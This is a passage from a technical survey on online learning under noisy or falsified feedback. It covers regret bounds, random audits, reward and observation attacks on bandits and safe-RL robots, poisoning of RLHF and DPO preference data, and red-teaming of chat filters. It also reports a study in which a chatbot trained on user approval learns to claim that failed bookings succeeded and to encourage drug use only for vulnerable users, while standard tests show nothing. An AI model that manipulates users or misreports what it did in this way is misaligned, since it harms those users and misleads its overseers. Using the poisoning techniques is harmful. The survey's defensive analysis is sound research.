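Aggarwal's algorithm, Ledger, uses the noisy readings to update Q, the running balance that measures budget violation and resets to zero. It then takes a gradient step on the loss plus the constraint, weighting the constraint by α(e^(αQ) − 1), where α is of order √(log T/T). The weight is zero when the balance is zero, so the resets do almost no harm. Ledger also cuts off readings beyond ±1/α so that one extreme error cannot inflate the weight.

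Expected regret is of order √T, and expected budget violation is of order √(T log T). For the filter, with σ = 1/2 and a million rounds, the theorem's constants bound regret by about 4,400 and budget violation by about 115,000, or 0.115 per round.

Two constraints may have the same slope and differ only by a small constant, which the learner has to detect through the noise. With Gaussian noise, any learner with regret of order √T therefore has a worst-case budget violation of at least order σ√(T log T), and a learner that keeps budget violation at order √T must have regret proportional to T. The upper and lower bounds on violation grow at the same rate, but in the example the lower bound is only about 500, and the upper bound is more than 200 times larger.

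Ledger adds up signed values because adding up only the positive parts of noisy readings would overstate the violation. If the filter is exactly at its limit in every round and the noise is Gaussian with σ = 1/2, half the readings are positive, and the positive parts average about 0.2 per round. Over a million rounds they would add up to a hard violation of about 200,000, when the true violation is zero.

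### Noise and a moving limit can look the same

A learner that doesn't know how the noise is distributed cannot correct for this. Aggarwal proves it with two worlds that produce identical readings. The loss is −x in both.

| | Fixed limit, noisy readings | Moving limit, exact readings |
|---|---|---|
| True limit | always 1/2 | 0 or 1, by coin flip |
| Error in the reading | +1/2 or −1/2, by coin flip | none |
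| Reading at setting x | x or x − 1, equally likely | x or x − 1, equally likely |
| Expected cost per round at setting x | regret of 1/2 − x | hard violation of x/2 |

The learner cannot tell the worlds apart, so its settings follow the same distribution in both. Whatever it plays, its regret in the fixed-limit world plus twice its hard violation in the moving-limit world is 1/2 per round. Over 10,000 rounds this adds up to 5,000, so either the regret or the hard violation must be at least a third of that, about 1,667. For comparison, √T is 100. A learner that always plays 1/3 achieves this minimum, with regret and hard violation both about 1,667. Always playing 0 gives a regret of 5,000 in the fixed-limit world, and always playing 1/2 gives a hard violation of 2,500 in the moving-limit world.

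This problem does not affect budget violation, because a setting of 1/2 works in both worlds. If the limit moves, overshoots of 1/2 and savings of 1/2 occur in random order, so the running balance grows only like √T.

Even a learner that knows the noise is Gaussian and knows σ cannot keep both regret and hard violation to order √T, or even T^0.99. The best always-safe setting depends on the lowest limit that can occur, which Gaussian noise makes hard to estimate. Two distributions of limits can have the same average, variance and many higher moments but different lowest values. Aggarwal uses such pairs to show that the larger of regret and hard violation is at least of order T(log log T/log T)². This bound matters only for very long runs. With σ = 1, its explicit form is about 220 for a million rounds, where √T is 1,000, and it overtakes √T only at around 40 million rounds.

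### When the error is a lie

A liar's errors need not average to zero. The following argument is not from the literature, but it takes only a few lines.

In the honest world, the filter's limit is 1/2 in every round and the reports are correct. In the lying world, the limit is 1/2 − δ, but someone reports it as 1/2. The reports are identical, so the learner's settings x_t again follow the same distribution. Its regret in the honest world, against a fixed setting of 1/2, is the sum of 1/2 − x_t. The sum of its true constraint values in the lying world is the sum of x_t − 1/2 + δ. Adding the two cancels the settings:

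regret in the honest world + violation in the lying world ≥ δT.

At least one of them is therefore δT/2 or more. With δ = 0.01 and a million rounds, δT/2 is 5,000, while √T is 1,000. Misreporting the cost by 0.002 per round is enough to raise the bound to √T.

This holds for terminal violation, and so for budget and hard violation too. The signed measures remained usable under noise because the errors cancelled, but the errors in these false reports all have the same sign. More rounds do not help, nor does full feedback if the reported functions are also false. A learner that knows δ can only choose which loss to accept. If it stays 0.01 below the reported limit, it never violates the true one, but its regret is 10,000 when the reports are true. If it follows the reports, it has no regret when they are true and a violation of 10,000 when they are false.

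### How much the standard algorithms lose

False information about losses does limited damage when the action set is bounded. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) shows briefly that an error in the reported slope changes that round's measured regret by at most the size of the error times D, the diameter of the action set. Gradient descent on the false slopes therefore has a true regret of order GD(√T + k), where k is the total slope error divided by G. About √T falsified rounds thus leave the usual rate unchanged. The paper's algorithm achieves a similar rate without a bounded action set, and the paper proves that this rate is the best possible. Ordinary methods are fragile when the action set is unbounded. In one simulation, flipping the sign of 20 of 400 slopes sent a standard learner's action far from the best one.

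The effect of lies about constraints depends heavily on their direction. Let C be the total size of the lies. Stradi and colleagues instead use C to measure how far the true limits move. A true overshoot can exceed the reported one by at most the size of the lie, so true hard violation is at most the reported hard violation plus C. If the lies only make harm look smaller, every always-safe action still looks safe, and the regret bound of Sinha and Vaze's exponential-penalty method still holds. In the example with δ = 0.01, regret is at most 2,002 and hard violation is at most about 70,800, of which 10,000 is due to the lies.

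False alarms can instead cause high regret. With the projection method, a single false report of a limit of 0 shuts the filter permanently, just as a true report would. If the true limit is 1/2 throughout, the comparator stays at 1/2, and the filter's regret over a million rounds is about 500,000.

The exponential-penalty method tolerates false reports much better. Sinha and Vaze did not consider them, but their proof leaves room for some. If a safe action x* falsely appears to exceed the limit by c in round t, its combined cost rises by Φ'(Q_t)·c, where Φ'(Q_t) is the current weight on violation. This weight never falls, so all false alarms together add at most Φ'(Q_T) times their total size. The proof already absorbs a term of Φ'(Q_T)·√T and has room for another of the same size. For the filter, both of the method's stated bounds therefore still hold when false alarms have a total size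 of up to √T. If the learner knows that the total may be larger, it can make the penalty grow more slowly. Regret then stays at order √T, while hard violation rises to order (√T + C)·log T.

### Bandit algorithms that tolerate false rewards

Earlier research on bandits found a similar dependence on C. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary may alter them. C is the sum over rounds of the largest alteration to any arm. The learner earns the altered rewards, so strictly speaking the adversary changes the true cost. Measuring regret on the original rewards would change it by at most 2C, which does not affect the conclusion.

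The standard elimination method tries all arms and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. It decides this after on the order of log T trials, so an adversary can get the best arm dropped by altering only those early rounds. Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the method side by side and choose at random which copy plays each round. If the total alteration is C, a copy that plays with probability 1/C receives only about one unit of it on average. That copy learns slowly but reliably, and it can remove arms from the faster copies. Regret then grows linearly with C, and the learner doesn't need to know C. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that this linear growth is unavoidable for a learner whose regret is logarithmic without alterations.

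*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a liar who sees which arm the learner chose before falsifying its reward. The liar picks a target arm and reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner plays any other. This makes any learner with logarithmic regret play the target in a constant share of the T rounds, and the expected number of lies is only of order log T. With two arms, a million rounds and an average reward of 1/2 for the target, that is about 55 lies, ignoring constants. The attack needs few lies because the liar lies only when the learner tries another arm, and a learner with low regret rarely tries arms that look bad.

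A learner that knows the lies total at most C can keep testing each arm until the adversary must have run out of them, so regret has to grow with the number of arms as well as with C. If one of d unrelated arms is good and the adversary makes it look bad, the learner may have to play each of the others for about C rounds before it finds the good one. For linear rewards with d dimensions, Di and Gu prove a matching upper bound. With K actions over T rounds, their regret is of order √(dT·log K) + dC, ignoring other logarithms, even though the adversary also chooses the true rewards. The best earlier result had √(d³T) as its first term. With 10 dimensions, 1,000 actions, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the two terms in Di and Gu's bound are about 8,300 and 10,000.

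A bandit algorithm that plays an action with probability p divides the observed reward by p, to make up for the rounds in which it didn't play that action. If an adversary lies only when the learner draws an action that had a 1% probability, this division multiplies each lie by 100. To avoid this, Di and Gu replace the 1/p weights with an estimator whose sensitivity does not depend on the sampling probability. Their algorithm must know C in advance, and for general action sets nobody has found an efficient version with the same rate.

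### Random audits

All these bounds become useless if C is proportional to T, so a learner facing unlimited lies needs some information from outside the reports. Suppose a trusted auditor measures the true constraint value in each round with probability p. In audited rounds, the learner replaces the report with

report + (true value − report)/p,

and in all other rounds it uses the report as it stands. On average this equals the true value, however false the report is. If the true value is +0.2, the report is 0 and p is 1%, the learner sees 20 in one round out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. Mitra and Gopalan (2019), in *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning*, use an estimator of the same form for losses, with a guess from past rounds in place of the report. A good guess makes the correction small. In their example, a learner that may look at the losses in only about √T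 rounds has regret of order √T if the best action's loss varies little, compared with T^(3/4) for the standard method.

Random audits turn a lie into something like honest noise, so Aggarwal's theorem may apply. It has four relevant conditions.

| Condition | With random audits |
|---|---|
| The error averages zero, given the past, the action and the true functions | Met if the opponent cannot foresee the audits |
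| The learner knows a bound σ² on the variance | Met if no lie exceeds a known size M; the variance is then at most M²(1 − p)/p |
| Slope estimates are right on average and have bounded variance | Met for the filter, whose slope is always 1; otherwise the auditor must measure slopes too |
| Some action is safe in every round | A separate assumption about the true limits |

If all four hold, Ledger keeps regret at order √T and budget violation at order √(T·log T/p), even if every report is false. However, the constants are large. For the filter, with lies of up to 1 and audits in 1% of rounds, σ is about 10. The bound on budget violation over a million rounds is then about 556,000, more than half of the maximum. Auditing 10% of rounds lowers it to about 218,000. With audits in 1% of rounds, it takes a hundred million rounds for the bound per round to fall to 0.06.

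The auditor must keep secret which rounds it will check. An opponent who knows them in advance can set the true limit to 1/2 in those rounds, and in the others set it to 1/2 − δ while reporting 1/2. The audits then find nothing wrong, and the two-worlds argument still gives a combined loss of at least δ(1 − p)T, or 9,900 in the earlier example.

An adversary that learns of the audit after setting the limit but before reporting can exploit the division by p. If it overstates the constraint value by 0.1 in an audited round, the correction makes the learner's figure 9.9 too low. Over a million rounds with 10,000 audits, lies totalling 1,000 then hide 99,000 units of overspending. The auditor therefore has to keep the choice of rounds secret until both the limit and the report are fixed. It can publish the result afterwards, since Aggarwal's theorem holds even if the adversary knows the past.

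### What audits can do for hard violation

The corrected figure is no better a guide to hard violation than any other noisy reading. Suppose the auditor checks half the rounds, the true limit is 1/2, and each report is wrong by 1/2 in either direction. The corrected figure is then too high or too low by 1/2 with equal probability, as in Aggarwal's fixed-limit world. Accurate reports of a limit that jumps between 0 and 1 reproduce the moving-limit world. A learner that sees only the corrected figures cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it cannot keep both regret and hard violation sublinear.

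A learner that knows which rounds the auditor checked can ignore the reports, use the exact values from those rounds, and act as if unaudited rounds had no limit. Every action that is safe in all rounds remains allowed, so the earlier regret theorems still apply. The auditor checks each overshoot with probability p, regardless of its size, so the expected total overshoot is the expected audited overshoot divided by p.

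For the filter, the projection method keeps the sum of audited overshoots to at most 1, the same bound as for all overshoots when every report is true. The expected hard violation is therefore at most 1/p for any number of rounds, or 100 when 1% of rounds are audited. For general convex problems, the same reasoning with the exponential penalty gives hard violation of order √(T/p)·log T, provided the auditor also measures slopes and the learner adjusts the penalty's growth to the number of audits. If the slopes and diameter are at most 1, this is about 550,000 for a million rounds with 1% of them audited, so this bound too is useful only for very long runs.

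These results require exact audits. If auditors make honest errors of an unknown kind, even checking every round gives Aggarwal's model, in which regret and hard violation cannot both be bounded sublinearly. This is a serious restriction when the auditors are people judging harm, because they often disagree.

### How many audits a learner needs

In bandit problems with fixed reward distributions, verifying a few rewards can be enough to counter false reports. Rangi and colleagues verify every reward during an initial test phase, then play the arm that did best and ignore all later reports. If one of two arms has an average reward 0.1 higher than the other, this takes about 1,400 verified rewards in a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, and false reports cannot change the outcome. An adversary who also sets the true rewards could defeat this plan by changing them after the test phase.

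If the lies are unlimited, no learner with N verified rewards can guarantee regret below order T·√(K/N) over T rounds with K arms, even when the reward distributions are fixed. For two arms, a million rounds and 10,000 checks, that is about 14,000. If the lies total at most C and the learner has B checks, Rangi and colleagues achieve regret of order min{C, T/√B}, ignoring logarithms and the number of arms. With the same numbers of rounds and checks, T/√B is 10,000, so the checks improve this bound only if C exceeds 10,000. Their main theorem covers a liar who must commit before seeing the chosen arm. The extension to a liar who sees it first requires the learner to know C.

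A learner can also use audits to find out which evaluators to trust. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026), the learner gets its rewards from several evaluators, some of whom are unreliable in some situations, and audits them at random with probability p. The regret bound includes a term of order √(T·d/p), where d measures how complicated the pattern of reliability can be, and a term εT, where ε is the bias the learner tolerates before it stops trusting an evaluator. With ε = 0.01, an evaluator who biases every score by slightly less than 0.01 can add up to about 10,000 to the learner's regret over a million rounds. This loss is linear in T, as in the two-worlds argument, but here it comes from the tolerance, so no audit rate removes it.

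Agents who lie for their own gain are easier to control than saboteurs. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) studies K agents who repeatedly compete for a resource and may exaggerate how much they need it. The mechanism audits only winners and adjusts how often it does so. Over T rounds, it makes on the order of K³·log T audits, and its loss compared with the best possible allocation is of order K², regardless of T. With five agents and a million rounds, that is about 1,700 audits, ignoring constants. So few audits suffice because the agents have future allocations to lose, which gives them a reason to report honestly. A saboteur who wants only to do harm has no such reason.

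## Experiments with falsified rewards, costs and ratings

In theory, an adversary who can choose when to falsify feedback needs to do so only a few times. Experiments confirm this for simple bandit algorithms, where one false reward can determine the algorithm's choices for millions of rounds. Simulated robots and language models are also easy to mislead, often while their performance scores stay high or rise. Some defences work, but most of these reduce performance, and a defence that stops one attack may fail against another.

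### One false reward in ten million rounds

In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Li and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who intercepts a bandit algorithm's rewards. The attacker sees which arm the algorithm chose and the resulting reward, and can change that reward by any amount before the algorithm receives it. The attacker wants the algorithm to keep playing a particular inferior arm, but does not know the arms' average rewards.

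The simulations used two arms and two standard learners. The ε-greedy learner usually plays the arm with the best average so far, but picks an arm at random in a shrinking share of rounds. The UCB ("upper confidence bound") learner adds a bonus to each arm's average, with a larger bonus for arms it has rarely tried, and plays the arm with the highest total.

| Learner | Rounds | Plays of the worse arm, no attack | Plays of the worse arm, attack |
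|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 10,000 | 6 | 9,994 |
| UCB | 10,000,000 | 156 | 9,999,998 |

Under attack, the UCB learner played the better arm only twice. The attacker does not alter the first reward from each arm, so a single false reward was enough. It lowered the arm's average so far that the exploration bonus, which grows very slowly, did not make up for it in ten million rounds. Inflating the inferior arm's rewards instead would require much more falsification in total, because the attacker would have to do it in almost every round.

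This kind of lie has to be large, and Jun and colleagues set no limit on its size. A system that records clicks as 0 or 1 would not accept such a value, so the attacker would have to lie repeatedly, as in the attack by Rangi and colleagues.

Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, later reduced the total falsification needed against UCB to order √(log T), a level Jun and colleagues had reached only when the attacker knew the length of the run in advance. With two arms whose averages differ by 0.1, noise of 0.1 and ten million rounds, the total is less than 1 unit, ignoring constants. According to *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026), Liu and Shroff built an attack in 2019 that works even if the attacker doesn't know the learner's algorithm. An attacker can also leave the rewards alone and secretly swap the arm the learner chose, so that the learner credits one arm with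 another's reward. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, showed that this steers UCB with total manipulation of order log T. If the learner is given a cap A on the total manipulation, their defence keeps regret at order log T or A, whichever is larger.

A simple defence, which *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses as a baseline, discards the highest and lowest readings of each arm before averaging the rest. It works when only a small share of each arm's readings are false. Discarding a small share would not have helped in the UCB simulation, where only one reading in ten million was false, because that reading was one of only two for the better arm.

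Other defences try every arm more often and require a wider gap before they treat an arm as inferior. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports a test with ten arms and 10,000 rounds, in which the attacker had a total budget of 200 and tried to make five of the arms appear to give a reward of −4. Over ten runs, the robust learner had much lower regret than the ordinary ones. The extra exploration these defences require is wasted when nobody attacks.

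The timing of the falsification also matters. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) tests learners that recommend ranked lists, comparing attacks spread over the run with attacks concentrated in the first rounds. With the same number of falsified rounds, the early attack hurt most algorithms more. The two robust algorithms still did best, and by a wider margin. For fixed reward distributions, this result supports Rangi and colleagues' plan to use a limited number of checks at the start.

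### Robots that break their limits and earn more

Safe reinforcement learning trains controllers for multi-step tasks with a limit on expected total cost. In the next experiments, an attacker shifts each sensor reading by at most ε after training has finished, so the controller acts on false information about its surroundings. The attacker does not alter the costs, which the experimenters measure from the robot's actual behavior.

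In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" on two tasks. In the run task, the robot earns reward for speed but must stay in a corridor and below a speed limit. In the circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that is partly outside the permitted area. One of their attacks alters the robot's sensor readings to make it collect as much reward as possible.

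| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone, run | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Ant, run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car, circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone, circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Ant, circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

An attacker can make a robot unsafe, without knowing the safety rule, by helping it get more reward than the best safe policy does. Any policy that gets more reward than that must break the cost limit. The best safe policy is also easy to push over the limit, because its cost is already at the limit whenever exceeding it would bring more reward.

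An operator who watches only the reward would see an improvement in four of the six tasks. An attack that lowers reward is more likely to raise an alarm, and it may do less harm. An older attack, designed to lower reward, often kept the robots away from the dangerous areas, and in the car's circle task it caused fewer violations than random noise. An operator would notice the reward-raising attack in the circle task, where the car lost a third of its reward and the drone lost more than four fifths. Monitoring the cost separately would expose the attack in every task, but only if the monitor does not rely on the falsified sensors.

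As a defence, Liu and colleagues trained controllers on readings that an attacker was altering. In the car's run task, this kept the cost at 0.04 or less under their two strongest attacks and lowered the normal reward by about 10%. In the drone's circle task, the normal reward fell by about half, and the average cost under attack was still between about 1 and 11.

### Attacks from recordings of safe driving

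The 2022 attacks needed access to the controller's internal calculations. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses 20 recordings of safe behaviour instead. The attacker infers the safety rule by comparing the recordings with its own practice runs in a similar environment. It also trains a stand-in controller, finds readings that mislead the stand-in, and feeds them to the real controller.

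With the largest shift tested, the simulated car in the run task broke its limit in about 257 of 300 steps, compared with 0.1 steps without an attack. In a driving simulator, average cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9, while reward fell only from 257 to 247. The attack worked about as well with recordings of another controller on the same task as with recordings of the controller under attack, so keeping a controller's own driving data secret offers little protection if similar data are public.

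Fan and colleagues also attacked a small real robot on an indoor track. It left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of 20 runs without an attack and none of 5 with random noise of the same size. They altered the compressed camera data inside the robot's software, which requires a break-in, and did not try to fool the camera from outside.

They then tested the controllers that Liu and colleagues had released, some of which Liu's team had trained by a different, "regularised" method. This method penalises a controller if small changes in its readings change its actions. The table gives average costs under the 2026 attack with ε = 0.10 and includes the regularised variant that did best.

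| Controller | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against the reward-raising attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained against the cost-raising attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Regularised, best variant | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

This reverses the ranking from 2022, when training under attack gave the safest controllers and regularised ones often failed. The size of the attack may explain part of the change, because Liu and colleagues trained and tested with ε at 0.05 for cars and 0.025 for drones. Regularisation should also help in theory, because Liu and colleagues proved a bound on the extra cost that grows with ε and with how sharply the controller's actions respond to its readings. But Fan and colleagues tested only one controller per defence and task, so the new ranking is not settled either. The protection also lowered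 the normal reward in the drone's run task from 1,137 to 553.

A plain safety margin required a smaller sacrifice. Cars trained with another algorithm drove more slowly and earned 7 to 15% less reward in the run task, but they had no violations with ε up to 0.10. At ε = 0.20, their average cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

The same experiments show that total violations can be misleading when runs end early. In the drone's circle task, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.20 nearly tripled the cost per step, but it also raised the share of runs that ended early from 4% to 94%. The total cost was lower at the larger settings because the drone had less time to break the rule. Hard violation would have the same flaw for any system that can crash.

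### Safe RLHF and its adjustable penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which language model developers use, resembles constrained online learning more closely. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because a single rating mixes usefulness with safety, the rater must decide whether a harmless refusal is better than a thorough but dangerous answer.

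Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately, and trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. The cost model gives harmful answers a positive number and harmless ones a negative number. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible answer, they limited the average instead:

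maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d sets how strict the limit is. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. The penalty weight λ rises when the average cost is too high and falls when it is low enough.

The weight λ plays the same role as the weight on violations in Sinha and Vaze's algorithm, but their weight never falls, and safe rounds do not offset violations. In Safe RLHF, harmless answers offset harmful ones. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies the constraint when d = 0. The constraint therefore corresponds to terminal violation, the most lenient of the three measures. The theorems do not apply in any case, because a language model's losses are not convex.

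Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current version and added the successful prompts to the training set. The share of answers that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and raters also found the final model more helpful. For comparison, the researchers tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable weight. The evaluation included prompts from the earlier attacks, but nobody adapted new attacks to the final model, so the 2.45% figure is weak evidence of how it would fare against a determined opponent.

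The costs in this method are themselves reports from a cost model, which misclassified about 15% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the second and third rounds. These errors need not average to zero during training, because the language model is rewarded more for a harmful answer if the cost model wrongly rates it as safe. Training can therefore come to favour answers whose costs the cost model underestimates.

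*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that change the limit. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet the limit with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both address the weakness of limiting only the average cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, while *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the adjustable penalty to models that also process images.

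### Poisoned preference data

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test on two open models, Pythia and Qwen, in which an attacker falsified 10% of the preference pairs to favour a chosen response. The models learned from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Afterwards, both models preferred the attacker's response on about 99% of the poisoned training pairs. On new prompts, the attack succeeded in 30% of cases with Pythia and 7% with Qwen. DPO makes one answer more likely relative to another, but the favoured answer may still be rare.

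Qwen's score on a helpfulness benchmark rose by 18.3 percentage points during the same training. As with the robots, a developer who watched only performance would have had good reason to keep the poisoned data.

Other experiments needed much less poisoned data. According to *SAFER* (2025), one team planted harmful hidden behaviour through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the data, and another manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack in which a malicious rater flips labels so that the model writes unusually long answers whenever the prompt begins with a certain word. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that larger models often generalise the poisoned behaviour more strongly.

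Theory is somewhat more reassuring. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites an analysis showing that an attacker who can only add pairs may need many of them to mislead training. The two findings may concern different goals. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), for example, derives how many pairs it takes to bring the model's whole policy close to a target. A hidden response to one word changes very little of the policy, so it should need far less data.

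An attacker may not need access to the training data. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied a user who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. Such a user can prompt the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer, and upvote that answer whenever it appears. If the developer later trains on the votes, the model may repeat the falsehood to all its users. Hillel and colleagues report that this can implant invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits.

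To measure the largest change such training could cause, they first put poisoned examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user could not do. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in answer to 93% of open questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

One user would rarely supply 10% of the feedback on a popular service. Among a million votes, 200 poisoned ones would be 0.02%. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, in which case a large user base protects the developer less than it seems to. Their own experiments used feedback records they built themselves, so the results do not show whether such votes would get through on a live service. *SAFER* lists several defences that filter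 suspicious preference data with rules of thumb or groups of models. Such filters can also remove honest ratings from people with unusual views.

### Raters who exaggerate

Raters may also misreport their preferences to make the model suit them. Suppose five raters prefer brevity levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the developer uses the average. If all five are honest, the result is 3. The fifth rater can move the average to 5 by reporting 15 instead of 5. The median would stay at 3 whatever number above 3 this rater reported.

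Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single strategic rater can make an existing aggregation method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater overstates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that if no rater can ever gain by lying, then in the worst case the model achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k raters, or 1% with 100 raters. This limit comes from voting theory, where a rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

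Their remedy leaves raters a small incentive to lie. The algorithm uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much they value each feature of an answer, then takes the median across raters for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. With d features and n comparisons per rater, a liar can gain at most order √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the possible policies well.

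The guarantee requires a lot of data. The loss in average satisfaction is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), and the second term exceeds the first unless n is at least k³. With 100 raters, each would have to make about a million comparisons, ignoring constants. The proof also assumes that the model can vary each feature independently, which is doubtful for features such as length and detail. These worst-case theorems do not show how much real raters gain by exaggerating.

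### Models that win approval by manipulation

A system's own actions can make its feedback false, even without an attacker or a dishonest rater. The household robot in the shower can corrupt its own reward, and a chatbot trained on user approval can do the same by telling users what they want to hear.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot gave personal support, booked tickets, advised on risky choices and answered political questions. Before this training, the model had been through safety training and mostly behaved well. After a few rounds of training on the ratings, it encouraged users to take drugs if they wanted encouragement, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

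In the personal support setting, they also tested what happens when only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and treated the other 98% properly. Averaging over all users would hide the harm. If each user in the 2% suffers a harm of 1 and everyone else suffers none, the average is 0.02, which would satisfy a limit of 0.05. Standard tests for toxicity and for flattering agreement with the user also showed no difference from the original model.

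Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed in conventional safety data, up to 75% of the training set. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about success and began talking users out of booking instead. In the support and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

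The results also held for larger models with up to 27 billion parameters, but no real users took part. The descriptions of vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible, although the effect persisted without these hints. Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the advice task unrealistic. The 2% experiment is more convincing because it requires only that a few users reward harmful answers.

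### The experimenter chooses the attacker

A successful attack shows a weakness at the strength tested, and the experimenter chooses that strength. In the drone's run task, Fan and colleagues' attack did less damage than random noise at ε = 0.05 and 0.10, but at 0.20 it caused violations in about 256 of 300 steps. If they had stopped at 0.10, they could have concluded that the drone resisted the attack. The units of ε also differ between tasks, so 0.10 may be a tiny error for one sensor and an implausibly large one for another.

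Evidence for a defence is weaker still, because it covers only the attacks that researchers have tried. Training under attack looked like the best protection for robots until another team used a different attack and a larger ε. A fair test would let the attacker study the defence first, and would also report how much reward the defence loses when there is no attack.

The systems are also small. The bandits have two to ten arms, most of the robot runs last 300 steps, and the language models are far smaller than the ones most people use. The same kind of poisoning succeeded at very different rates on Pythia and Qwen, even though both are small, so neither result is a reliable estimate for a third model.

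## Red-team tests of chat models and their filters

In the experiments with falsified feedback, researchers chose an attack and its strength. Red-teaming, the organised search for ways to make a system break its rules, leaves those choices to people or programs that keep trying until something works. Red-teamers of chat models usually act as jailbreakers, users who try to persuade a model to break its rules. Three tests of Anthropic's filters alone involved about 10,000 hours of such attempts, and the best-defended models have become much harder to break. But chat models don't meet the assumptions of the theorems in any useful way, so tests are the only evidence that their defences work.

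### A chat model as a learner with limits

We can apply the theorems by treating each prompt as a round. The action consists of the model's weights, its filters and their thresholds, which the developer fixed before the prompt arrived. The loss is low if the answer is useful, and the constraint value is the harm the answer does, or zero if it does none. A jailbreaker who studies earlier answers before writing the next prompt is a reactive adversary.

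| Assumption of the theorems | Chat model under attack |
|---|---|
| Some action is safe in every round | Refusing everything is safe; possibly no useful setting is |
| Losses and constraints are convex with bounded slopes | False for neural networks, and for filters that either block or pass |
| The learner sees the harm after each round | Only if someone recognises it |
| The learner updates before the next round | Rarely, because many prompts arrive between updates |

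Suppose a filter gives a harmful answer a danger score of 0.6 and blocks everything above its threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.599 to 0.601 lets the whole answer through, so the slope of harm with respect to the threshold has no bound. A developer can restore convexity by choosing at random from a fixed list of filters, because expected loss and expected harm are linear in the probabilities of choosing each filter. The guarantee then covers only expected harm, as in the results of Stradi and colleagues, which have the same weakness.

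An unnoticed jailbreak is recorded as a safe round, so it has the same effect as a false report that hides harm. Random audits could correct for this if they caught every kind of violation equally often, but jailbreakers have good reason to look for the kinds that monitors miss.

Slow updates also increase violations. Suppose a service gets a million attack prompts a day for a year, and its violations grow as √T, where T is the number of rounds, with no constant factor. If the filter learned after every prompt, there would be about 19,000 violations among 365 million prompts. If it learns once a day, each day is a single round in which up to a million prompts can cause violations, so the same rule allows √365 × 1,000,000, or about 19 million. The problem is worse for models with published weights, because the developer no longer hosts them and cannot patch them, as the UK AI Security Institute's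 *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) points out.

### When refusing everything is the only safe action

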